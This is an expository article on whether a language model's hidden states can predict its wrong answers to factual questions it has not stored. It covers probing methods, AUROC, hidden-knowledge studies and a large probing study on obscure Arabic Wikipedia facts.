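# Predicting a Language Model's Wrong Answers from Its Internal States When It Has Not Stored the Right One

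## What it means for an answer to be missing, and why errors may still be predictable

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. It stores the facts it can produce without looking anything up in its parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. When a user asks for a fact that isn't stored there, the model usually answers anyway, as fluently as usual. Researchers call this hallucination, though the word covers other failures too.

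Developers would like to catch such answers before anyone relies on them, and one family of methods looks for warning signs in the model's internal computation. If a model has stored Canberra as the capital of Australia but still outputs "Sydney", a detector might pick up the conflict between the two. When the model has not stored the right answer, there is no such conflict, so a detector would need some other sign that the output is wrong.

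Most of the evidence on this question comes from open models with 1 to 120 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download and inspect. The tasks are mostly short factual questions with a single right answer.

### Hidden states, probes and AUROC

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Leaving out some details, the rule is

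x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ − 1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where x(i, ℓ) is the vector for token i after layer ℓ. The term a comes from the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The term m comes from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block that works on one token at a time. The vector x(i, ℓ) is a hidden state, also called an activation. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the last layer's hidden state at the last token, so whatever the model is going to answer has to arrive there.

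A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's hidden states. To build a probe that predicts errors, a researcher runs the model on many questions, saves the hidden states, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains the classifier to predict the mark, without changing the model. Most probes in this field are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, add up the results, and turn the sum into a score.

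Probes are kept that simple to limit how much they can memorise. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes a control in which experimenters replace the labels with random ones, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising. Non-linear probes tended to do nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, whereas linear probes showed a wider gap. The review also warns that a successful probe establishes a correlation, not that the model uses the information. A correlation is enough for flagging likely errors, but not for concluding that the model "knows" it is wrong.

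The usual score for a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC needs no cut-off between "safe" and "risky" and does not depend on what share of the answers are wrong, so it does not show how many of the alarms would be false in practice.

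A probe's high AUROC also means little until it is compared with a surface baseline, a predictor that reads no hidden states and relies instead on things like the length of the question, the popularity of its subject or the text of the answer. The useful measure is how far the probe beats that baseline. In one task in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), the label depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed knowledge base. For Qwen, one of the two models in the study, knowing which identifier appeared was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.9826. Adding hidden states to the information available from outside the model raised AUROC by 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama. On a multiple-choice task, hidden states alone did worse but added more, raising AUROC by 0.0289 for Qwen and 0.0596 for Llama.

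### How a model recalls a fact it has stored

Knowing how a model recalls a stored fact helps show where a missing one might affect its internal states. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced recall in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion, 28 layers), using about 1,200 queries for each. A typical query is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation and Apple is the attribute.

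In the early layers, the hidden state at the subject's last token gains information related to the subject, a stage Geva and colleagues call enrichment. They converted hidden states into words with the projection the model applies at its final layer, and looked at the fifty top-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" these included Marvel, Avenger and Stark. By the middle and upper layers, close to half of the fifty were words that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing out the early MLP updates at the subject's last token cut this share by about 88%, while zeroing out the attention updates there cut it by less than 30%.

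Meanwhile, the relation travels to the last token of the query, where attention heads in the upper layers use it to extract the matching attribute from the enriched subject. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the predicted answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the words that express the relation, at earlier layers, lowered it by 35 to 45%. In 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, at least one attention update to the last token had the final answer as its top word. The same answer had ranked, on average, around 1,000th in the subject's hidden state, so the heads were selecting it from many candidates rather than just copying the top-ranked one.

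Later papers often reduce the account to three steps. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes early layers as enriching information about the subject, middle layers as carrying it to the last token, and upper layers as extracting the attribute.

Geva and colleagues kept only queries that the models answered correctly, so their experiments describe successful recall, and how it fails has to be inferred. The roles of attention and MLP layers also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that the earliest attention layers contributed more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The broad idea that a subject gathers attributes on its way through the network still holds, but the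 exact place to put a probe may differ between model families.

### Three sources of a wrong answer

Recall can go wrong in different ways, and what a detector could hope to find depends on which.

A model makes an ignorance error when it answers a question wrongly and has not stored the right answer. For example, Cheang and colleagues use the prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", which a model with nothing stored about Brenda Johnston may complete with "Portland". An answer counts as stored if some test can get it out of the model without outside help, for instance by sampling many replies or having the model rank candidates.

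A model may also have learned a wrong association instead of the right answer. For example, "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" occur together so often in training text that a model may give Chicago as Obama's birthplace. This is an associated error, meaning one driven by a strong learned link to the subject.

Or the model may have the answer and not use it, which is an error despite knowledge. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) contains an unusually clean case. On trials where the model had output the wrong candidate value, a linear probe on the final layer still identified the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, or 37 times the chance rate. (The values stood in the prompt, so this is information present and unused, and not a fact from training.)

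These categories overlap. A model that outputs "Chicago" may also have Honolulu stored, in which case the error is both associated and despite knowledge. Nobody can tell from the text of the answer whether the model has Honolulu stored. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with a two-by-two grid of whether a model has the knowledge and whether it expresses that knowledge honestly. A false answer can come from a model that has the fact or from one that lacks it, and the two cases call for different remedies.

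In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured how often each source of error occurs by locating where recall failed in three models of 6 to 7 billion parameters. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the right answer had ever entered the top 1% of the vocabulary in the MLP outputs at the subject's last token. They counted the error as an enrichment failure if it never had, and as an extraction failure if it had. Enrichment failures made up 22.1% of the errors in Llama-2, 30.2% in Pythia and 67.3% in GPT-J. Interventions on the hidden states supported this split, since early MLP outputs contributed most to the enrichment failures and late attention outputs contributed most to the extraction failures. In extraction failures, the subject also tended to have a stronger link to the wrong answer than to the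 right one, as in the Obama example.

The 1% threshold is generous, though. For Llama-2 it includes 320 tokens, and a common country name could be among them for reasons that have little to do with the particular subject. So the remaining 77.9% of Llama-2's errors probably include many where the model had not stored the right answer.

In larger models, failed recall accounts for a larger share of the errors. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. Encoding failures fell from 85% of the facts in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma3 to 23% in the 27-billion version. GPT-5 and Gemini-3, among the strongest models when the study appeared, encoded 95 to 98%. Yet these two models failed to recall 26 to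 34% of the facts when asked directly, and 11 to 12% even when they could reason first. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, where extra effort brings up a word one already knows. Consistent with this comparison, models built for reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts they had missed on direct questions when they reasoned first, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

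How much missing answers contribute to the problem depends on the model and the facts. They are most of the problem for a small open model asked about Wikipedia, but only a small part of it for GPT-5 on the same questions. Wikipedia facts are relatively prominent, so the encoding rates may not carry over to other material.

### Predicting an error without knowing the answer

Predicting whether an answer will be wrong takes far less information than finding the right answer. Choosing the right birthplace from a thousand equally likely towns takes about ten bits, while judging an answer right or wrong takes at most one. If a model has no record of Brenda Johnston, no probe can extract those ten bits from it, but a probe might still extract most of the one bit needed to predict whether the model's answer will be wrong.

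A detector can predict an error in two ways. It may detect that the model lacks the fact, which concerns the question and holds for any answer the model could give, or it may detect that the specific answer "Portland" is false. Both produce a warning before the same wrong answer, so it is easy to mistake one for the other from a single overall score.

One argument against predicting such errors is a thought experiment. Suppose two worlds differ only in where Brenda Johnston was born, Portland in the first and Leeds in the second, and nothing in the model's training text reflects the difference. Identical training then produces the same model in both worlds. Asked where she was born, it computes the same hidden states and answers "Portland" in both, which is true only in the first. A detector that uses only hidden states must give both answers the same score, so it can't distinguish the true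 one from the false one.

Another, more practical reason for pessimism is that networks may behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data and often be wrong with high confidence. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the prevailing view in machine learning before disputing it. If unfamiliar questions scattered the hidden states in all directions, a probe would have no common pattern to learn.

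The thought experiment is sound, but it proves less than it seems to. It rules out telling a true guess from a false one when the truth left no trace in training. It does not rule out noticing that the model is guessing. And a guess among many candidates is nearly always wrong: with k equally likely answers, a blind guess fails with probability 1 − 1/k, which is 99% for a hundred candidates. A detector that recognises ignorance gets its error prediction from those odds, without any information about the fact itself. (With a yes-or-no question the odds are even, and recognising ignorance predicts almost nothing.)

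This reply needs the empirical premise that a model's hidden states differ when it has not stored the answer. The recall route gives a reason to expect this. If the model has stored few attributes for a subject, enrichment has little to add, and little information specific to the subject can reach the last token. The missing information would then show up as a weak signal in the hidden states.

Kang and colleagues found that as inputs became less familiar, their networks' outputs drifted towards a constant, close to the best single prediction a network could make if it had to ignore its input. For a classifier, that prediction is the overall frequency of each label. They traced the drift to the representations of unfamiliar inputs, which fitted the later layers' weights poorly and shrank as they passed through, until the fixed terms in the network determined the output. By analogy, a language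 model with a weak signal for "Brenda Johnston" would answer with some common city. This is only an analogy, since nearly all of the eight datasets consisted of images and the one text model was a small classifier. The pattern also failed on some inputs, including adversarial ones.

In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained a simple probe to predict what share of questions about a subject a model would answer correctly. They gave each model the words "This document describes" followed by the subject's name. The probe's only input was the hidden states at the name's last token, taken from about three-quarters of the way up the network, so it had no access to the questions or answers. Across six models, from GPT-2 XL to models of 13 billion parameters, its predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68.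 The subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32, so the probe picks up more than popularity. When the researchers trained LLaMA2 further on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects, the probe's scores for those subjects rose, as expected if the probe tracks what the model has stored.

A correlation of 0.6 leaves most of the variation unexplained. There is also only one score per subject, rather than one per question. Pythia, one of the models tested, correctly answered about two-thirds of twelve questions on George Washington, and a single score for Washington cannot identify which ones it got wrong.

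Liang and colleagues moved the probe to the last token of the question, by which point the model has read the relation being asked about. In five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the probe distinguished known questions from unknown ones with more than 85% accuracy in most setups, again before the model had written anything. They counted a question as known if all five sampled answers scored high on consistency and as unknown if all five scored low. The doubtful cases in between got neither label, which made the test easier. Even so, the premise that missing knowledge leaves a readable trace looks plausible for models of this size. None of these experiments shows whether a particular guess is true.

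### A worked example

How much can a detector achieve if it recognises ignorance and nothing else? The numbers that follow are invented, to make the arithmetic visible.

A model answers 1,000 questions. It has stored the right answers to 600 of them and gets 95% of those questions right. It has not stored the right answers to the other 400 and gets 10% of those right by luck. A detector measures only whether the right answer is stored, giving one low risk score to all questions where it is and one high score to all the others. In a variant of this case, the model has stored a wrong association for 200 of the 400 questions and always gets them wrong. The detector can't distinguish these associations from stored right answers, so it gives those 200 questions the low score. The other rates are unchanged.

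| Case | Group of questions | Right | Wrong | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance only | Known (600) | 570 | 30 | Low |
| Ignorance only | Unknown (400) | 40 | 360 | High |
| With wrong associations | Known (600) | 570 | 30 | Low |
| With wrong associations | Unknown, no association (200) | 20 | 180 | High |
| With wrong associations | Unknown, wrong association (200) | 0 | 200 | Low |

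In the simple case, 360 of the 390 wrong answers (92.3%) get the high score, and so do 40 of the 610 right answers (6.6%). If we draw one wrong and one right answer at random, the chance that the wrong one scores higher is 0.923 × 0.934, or about 0.863, and the chance of a tie is about 0.132. The AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is 0.863 + 0.066, or about 0.93.

That would look excellent in a results table, but the detector has no information about whether any answer is true. It gives all 400 unknown questions the same score, so it cannot separate the 40 lucky guesses from the 360 wrong answers, and its AUROC within that group is exactly 0.5. This failure has little effect on the overall score, since a detector that also cleared all 40 lucky guesses would reach only 0.96. To find out whether a probe detects false answers or only missing knowledge, a researcher has to score it on the unknown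 questions alone.

Adding the wrong associations barely lowers the model's accuracy, from 610 right answers to 590. But the detector now gives the high score to only 180 of the 410 wrong answers (43.9%), along with 20 of the 590 right ones (3.4%), and its AUROC falls to 0.70. As in the simple case, 90% of the answers it flags are wrong. Among the answers it doesn't flag, however, the share that are wrong rises from 30 of 600 (5%) to 230 of 800 (about 29%).

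## Is the answer really absent? Testing for knowledge the model never states

The worked example stipulated which 400 answers the model had not stored. Nobody can look that up in a real model. Researchers label an answer "not stored" when some test fails to bring it out, but a better test might have succeeded.

The usual test is repeated sampling. A language model normally picks each token at random from the probabilities it computes, so its answer to the same question can vary between tries. If the model gives the right answer with probability p on each try, the chance that all n tries miss it is (1 − p)^n. Some labels in this field are based on eight wrong answers out of eight, which is still compatible with a p as high as about 31% at the usual 5% level. A thousand wrong answers out of a thousand lower that limit to about 0.3%.

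Sampling can also make a model seem to know an answer it doesn't. If a model guesses blindly and is right once in a thousand tries on average, it has a 63% chance of giving the right answer at least once in a thousand samples, so a single right answer is weak evidence that the model knows it.

More samples give a better estimate of p, but p measures only how often the model produces the answer. It does not measure whether a model can store an answer that it practically never produces.

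### Knowledge as a ranking

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, trained a linear probe on hidden states at the answer tokens. The probe detected errors better than existing methods, and they concluded that models encode information about the truthfulness of their outputs. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, point out that a probe like this, which classifies single answers as right or wrong, may only be detecting the model's uncertainty.

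Their definition of knowledge therefore compares answers to the same question. Take a question q, its correct answers (including rewordings such as "Paris" and "the city of Paris") and a set of plausible wrong answers of the same type. A scoring function S gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that scoring function, is

K = (correct–wrong pairs in which S ranks the correct answer higher) / (all correct–wrong pairs)

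If K equals 1, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, which Gekhman and colleagues treat as full knowledge. K is close to an AUROC for a single question, except that ties count as zero. The detector in the worked example, which detected only whether the model lacked the answer, reached an AUROC of 0.93 across questions. Its K would be 0, because it gives all answers to a question the same score.

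Gekhman and colleagues compared three scoring functions that use only the model's output probabilities with one that uses its hidden states:

- the probability of producing the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities;
- the same probability adjusted for length, so that long answers don't lose out;
- P(True), the probability that the model labels the answer correct when a prompt shows it the question and the answer and asks for a verdict;
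- a linear probe on the hidden states that the model computes from the question followed by the answer.

A model has hidden knowledge in this sense if the probe's average K is higher than the best output-based score's average K by a statistically significant margin.

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. Lucky guesses are unlikely on such questions because there are, for example, billions of possible spouses, compared with only about 200 capital cities. For each question, the researchers collected the model's default answer and 1,000 random samples. The reference answer was missing from these for 64% of the questions, so they added it. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, marked the answers.

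A probe trained on a model's answers, each marked right or wrong, may learn to detect missing knowledge instead of false answers. This is because most right answers come from questions where the model has the fact, and most wrong ones from questions where it doesn't. To avoid this, Gekhman and colleagues trained only on questions that the model answered correctly by default. They paired each right answer with a wrong one drawn from the same model at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more frequent. Since the model can answer every question in this training set, the probe can't tell right answers from wrong ones by detecting missing knowledge.

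In all twelve combinations of model and relation, the probe ranked answers better than any output-based score, and every difference was statistically significant. The average gap was 57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama and 40% over the three models. If the 40% is a simple average, Mistral's gap was about 49%. These gaps are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. The models were often better at judging an answer than at producing it, and P(True) was the best output-based score in every combination. It did especially well for Llama, which is why Llama's gap is small.

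Gekhman and colleagues show the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" in full. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's scores for six candidate answers were as follows.

| Candidate | Correct | Answer probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
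| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |

Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and the probe scores the correct candidate higher in all eight. The margins are thin, though, with "Volvo" only 0.015 ahead of "BMW Group". A probe can also rank the answers to one question perfectly and still be poor at detecting wrong answers. Here even the top score is below 0.5, so a yes-or-no classifier with that cut-off would reject all six candidates, including the two correct ones.

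### Right answers that never appear

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. Gekhman and colleagues also made a stricter count of questions where no sample was correct, the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, and K was 1. On average, 7.2% of questions met all three conditions.

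If a researcher labelled an answer "not stored" after 1,000 failed samples, between one in eight and one in six of those labels would conflict with the probe's ranking (7.2 or 9 out of 56). An answer the model never produces may still be stored, and labels based on fewer samples are presumably less reliable.

Using the probe to choose among sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2%, for the models' default answers, to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least, going from 22.7% to 23.7% with the samples alone and to 27.6% with the reference answer added. A large relative gap in ranking can therefore coexist with few recoverable answers. A perfect judge choosing among the samples would have reached 44.3%, so the probe missed many right answers that the models did produce. Gekhman and colleagues suggest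 that some of those answers were guesses.

It is less clear that a top ranking proves the model has stored the answer. Recognising the reference answer on a list takes less information than recalling it. A model that has stored nothing about a novel might still favour a French name because the title is French. The probe may also respond to how an answer is worded. The right answers in its training data all matched the reference wording, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce odder strings. A baseline that uses only the text of the answer would show how much this matters. Likelihood is a less promising explanation. The right answers in training were the model's own default choices, so a probe that had only learned to favour likely answers would rank an answer the model never produced near the bottom.

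Marking errors could also affect the results, because full knowledge requires every pair to be in order, so one wrong mark can create or remove a case. The marking model's decisions matched human checks on more than 99% of answers, but nearly all of those answers were plainly wrong and easy to mark. Of the answers it accepted as correct, about 9% were wrong for the manufacturer questions and none were wrong for the record label questions.

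Studies that use only a model's outputs also find stored answers that the model fails to give when asked. Calderon and colleagues tested whether models had stored a fact by giving them the original passage leading up to it. They suggest that some hidden knowledge may be ordinary knowledge that needs the right context. In their example, a model can answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fails when asked which band played its first gig there. In multiple-choice form, models did no worse on such reversed questions than on direct ones.

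Calderon and colleagues also found that the strongest models encoded rare facts nearly as often as popular ones. The gap was a few percentage points for encoding but often more than 25 points for recall. Researchers who want examples of missing knowledge tend to choose obscure facts, but for the largest models, obscurity gives little assurance that a fact is missing. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their storage test may miss some encoded facts.

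*Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that letting a model reason before it answers made correct answers available that were otherwise effectively unreachable, even for simple questions with no steps to work through. Reasoning helped partly because the additional tokens allowed more computation, regardless of their content, and partly because the model first produced related facts, which made the right one easier to retrieve. A label of "not stored" is therefore specific to the prompt, number of samples and amount of reasoning used in the test. Some researchers also try steering, which means changing the hidden states directly to see whether the model then gives the right answer.

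If any of these tests reliably brings out the answer, that is good evidence that the model has stored it, but even if they all fail, another test might succeed. The same limit applies to *Inside-Out*, which tried only one kind of linear probe. That was enough for its purpose, since one successful probe can show that hidden knowledge exists, but a failed probe can't show that the knowledge is missing.

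### How much of the knowledge is really hidden?

Several papers in 2026 tested whether probes find anything that the output or visible text does not already contain. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 candidate conclusions followed from a list of premises. Half of them did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, on types of argument that were not in the probe's training data.

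Most of this apparently hidden knowledge had reached the output. A model gives every possible next token a raw score before converting the scores into probabilities. The YES score minus the NO score ranked the conclusions by validity with an AUROC of 0.887. This difference tended to be lower for invalid conclusions, but never low enough for the model to answer NO. When Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off by a single fitted amount, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the model, the output scores reached AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.980, against 0.989 for the probe, so the hidden states added very little.

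This explanation doesn't apply directly to *Inside-Out*. K depends only on the order of the answers, so a badly placed cut-off can't lower it, and P(True) already uses the model's output when the model is asked to judge an answer. A milder version of the problem may remain, because P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score of 0.980, and that tie counts as a failure under K.

Villuri and colleagues' second objection is that the candidate answers can themselves contain clues. In the logic task, a probe still scored 0.817 without the premises, because some false conclusions are implausible in their own right. The researchers therefore designed a task in which the candidate alone does not reveal whether it is correct. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and the candidate answer is a possible final position.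 Every wrong position is the true endpoint of some other path with the same number of moves. A classifier given only the candidate scored exactly 0.500, as intended.

On paths of four to six moves, Qwen3-0.6B's output scores reached 0.538 and the probe reached 0.581, so there was little for either to detect. On paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704. This gap is wider than in the logic task, which weakens the general claim that the output already contains most of the information a probe can find. With the clues removed, hidden states still added some information when the model could partly solve the problem.

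The third objection applies to most studies in this field, which let the model write an answer and then probe for correctness. Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves and built a surface baseline from ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness. With strict marking, the baseline reached 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model, against 0.818 for hidden states, and combining the two gave no improvement. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot in the text. Marking by keyword overlap made the problem worse. It counted 15.7% of answers as correct, while two stronger models accepted only 5.5%, and it created apparent internal signals that were really effects of wording.

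It is unclear how far this finding applies to factual recall, which Villuri and colleagues did not test. They used logic and grid tasks on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Short factual answers offer fewer clues of this kind, since "Portland" and "Leeds" are equally complete answers. The result is best taken as showing that every probing study should include a surface baseline and one based on output scores.

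Hidden states have sometimes kept an advantage when other researchers added such baselines. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times, and examined 412 answers that had not stated a result after 48 tokens. Hidden states at that point predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens so far and 0.641 for a classifier based on the words in the prompt and the answer. These figures are rough because only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong. Hidden states did not beat every predictor based on visible text when the comparison ran across different questions, but some signal remained between two answers to the same question, which is the comparison used in K.

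Hidden states may help predict whether a model will answer correctly without reflecting what that model has stored. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using hidden states for the question from either that model or a different one. On standard evaluations, the answering model's own states gave no advantage over the other model's. Much of what such classifiers learn may therefore be which questions are hard for language models in general.

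The choice of output score also affects what such a comparison can show. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers over fifty questions, then scored new answers by how far their hidden states lay along that direction. They reported that this score picked out right answers on multiple-choice benchmarks more often than the model's answer probabilities did. But Gekhman and colleagues found answer probability less informative than P(True) in every setting they tried, so a score that beats answer probability does not show that the information is missing from the output.

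The evidence for hidden factual knowledge thus comes mainly from *Inside-Out* and from behavioural tests like Calderon and colleagues'. It is reasonably good for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the 40% gap probably overstates how much usable knowledge the models cannot access. Anyone who labels questions as unknown to a model will therefore mislabel some of them, though how many is unknown. An error detector that works on such questions might succeed partly because the model had stored some of the answers.

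### Invented authors as near-certain ignorance

One way around the labelling problem is to ask about things that don't exist. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, note that there is no true oracle for what a model has stored. The ideal would be a model trained from scratch on text that provably excludes a given fact, which costs too much to be practical. Instead they used TOFU, a public set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 made up the authors, so a model trained before the set's release has no source from which to learn about them. (A model trained later may have come across the set itself, so the guarantee weakens with time.)

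Peleg and colleagues compared 100 of these questions with 96 about Harry Potter in ten models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. For each question they computed a difference vector,

d = h(original text) − h(text with the names replaced)

where h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, averaged over all tokens. Replacing "Harry Potter" with "Alex Ryden" keeps the grammar and removes the familiar name, so the difference should mostly reflect what the model associates with that name. If the model has stored a coherent body of knowledge, they reasoned, the vectors for different questions should point in similar directions. If it has stored nothing, the vectors should scatter.

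To measure scatter, they split the questions into ten batches, averaged the vectors in each and rescaled the averages to length 1. They then took the mean squared distance between these directions, which equals 2 minus twice their average cosine similarity. It is 0 if all the directions coincide and 2 if they are at right angles. For Llama-2-7B, at one fixed layer, the scatter was 0.800 for Harry Potter and 1.543 for the invented authors. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the values were nearly equal, at 1.116 and 1.151. When they chose the layer that maximised the separation, all nine of their measures showed a statistically significant difference between the two sets.

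The size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of layer. One related measure separated the two sets by 21.5 standard deviations at its best layer. In a rerun on nine models, at a fixed 80% of the network's depth, the separation was 1.65. That is still large, and because the fixed depth needs no tuning for each model, the separation is not just a result of picking the layer. But Peleg and colleagues list every model at only one layer, and there the same measure gave a difference in the wrong direction for two of the four Qwen models.

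The separation is also a doubtful measure of knowledge, because all the Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world with a shared cast, while the invented questions cover many unrelated authors. The difference vectors for a hundred questions about real, well-known authors might scatter too. Peleg and colleagues repeated the comparison with Star Wars and with a second set of Harry Potter questions, but each of those sets also concerns a single fictional world.

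Even in the "known" set, which covers Harry Potter, the ten models answered only between 4% and 32% of the questions correctly. They answered none of the questions about invented authors correctly. The models had clearly been trained on text about Harry Potter, but they could not supply most of the facts tested. The experiment therefore contrasts a familiar subject with an unfamiliar one. Each hidden state was also computed from text that included the reference answer, so the method as tested does not predict an error before the model answers.

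Invented entities are still the clearest examples of ignorance, and a detector that fails on them is unlikely to work on subtler cases. But they cover only the extreme case, where the model has stored nothing about the subject. The training data may say a great deal about a real person without giving their birthplace. The name is then familiar, and the early layers supply many attributes but not the one the question asks for. In other cases, training may have linked the person strongly to the wrong city, as with Obama and Chicago. A detector that responds to unfamiliar names could miss both kinds of error even if it flagged every invented author.

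## Detecting unknown facts before the model answers: a study of 791,060 obscure facts

Many real facts appear rarely or never in a model's training data. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 791,060 such facts. For three of the models, they also trained probes to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it could answer. This is the clearest test so far of errors caused by a lack of knowledge, because the models hardly ever guess these facts correctly.

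### The facts and the labels

The facts come from a July 2025 copy of Arabic Wikipedia and mostly concern Arab culture. GLM-5.2, a model not used in the later tests, wrote separate Arabic and English questions about each fact, with a reference answer and the supporting sentence from the article. A judge model compared 1,500 reference answers with their supporting sentences and found no contradictions, but 12.1% of the sentences did not fully establish the answer.

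The five models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and gpt-oss-120B, where the last number gives the parameters in billions. Qwen and gpt-oss reason before answering by default. Each model answered every question eight times, with some randomness in the sampling, and the share of right answers determined the label:

- **known**, if at least 75% were right (six of eight);
- **weak**, if at least 25% but less than 75% were right (two to five of eight);
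- **unknown**, if less than 25% were right (none or one of eight).

The labels adapt a scheme from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). That paper's test for "unknown" was stricter, because the model had to get all 170 answers wrong across ten different prompts. Even so, 36% of the facts in its dataset were unknown to Google's PaLM 2-S.

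In the Arabic Wikipedia set, the share of unknown facts ranged from 67% for gpt-oss in English to 93% for Llama in Arabic. Popularity reduced this share surprisingly little. Even among facts from the most-viewed tenth of the set, it was at least 58% for every model.

### The probe and its controls

Like Gottesman and Geva, Aijaz and colleagues read the hidden states before the model generates any text, but they score individual questions rather than subjects. They trained probes for Llama and the two Gemma models, using 5,000 facts for each. The facts were split evenly between Arabic and English, and within each language between known and unknown. For this test, a fact counted as unknown if none of the eight answers was right.

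The researchers ran each question through the model once, took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the answer began, and fitted a linear classifier at every layer. On held-out facts, the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.953 for Llama (layer 16 of 32), 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B (layer 33 of 48) and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B (layer 39 of 60). Scores levelled off after the middle of the network, so the exact layer matters little. *Analyzing LLMs’ Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, by Xiao, Chan and colleagues, also located this kind of signal in the middle to middle-upper layers, across several languages.

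Aijaz and colleagues ran several controls to check that the probes were not picking up something trivial.

| Control | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | About 0.5 |
| Same constant input for every question | 0.5 |
| Hidden state at layer 0 | About 0.5 |
| Length of the question only | At most 0.58 |
| Popularity only | 0.57 (Llama), 0.60 (Gemma-4-12B), 0.57 (Gemma-4-31B) |
| Full probe, questions matched for length | 0.831 (Gemma-4-31B) |

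Length and popularity can't explain the result on their own. But matching for length lowered the score for Gemma-4-31B from 0.890 to 0.831, so length, or something that goes with it, may account for part of the signal. The layer-0 control is weaker than it looks, because every prompt ends with the same template token, and before the first layer that token's vector contains nothing about the question. The expected score there is therefore 0.5, whatever clues the wording contains.

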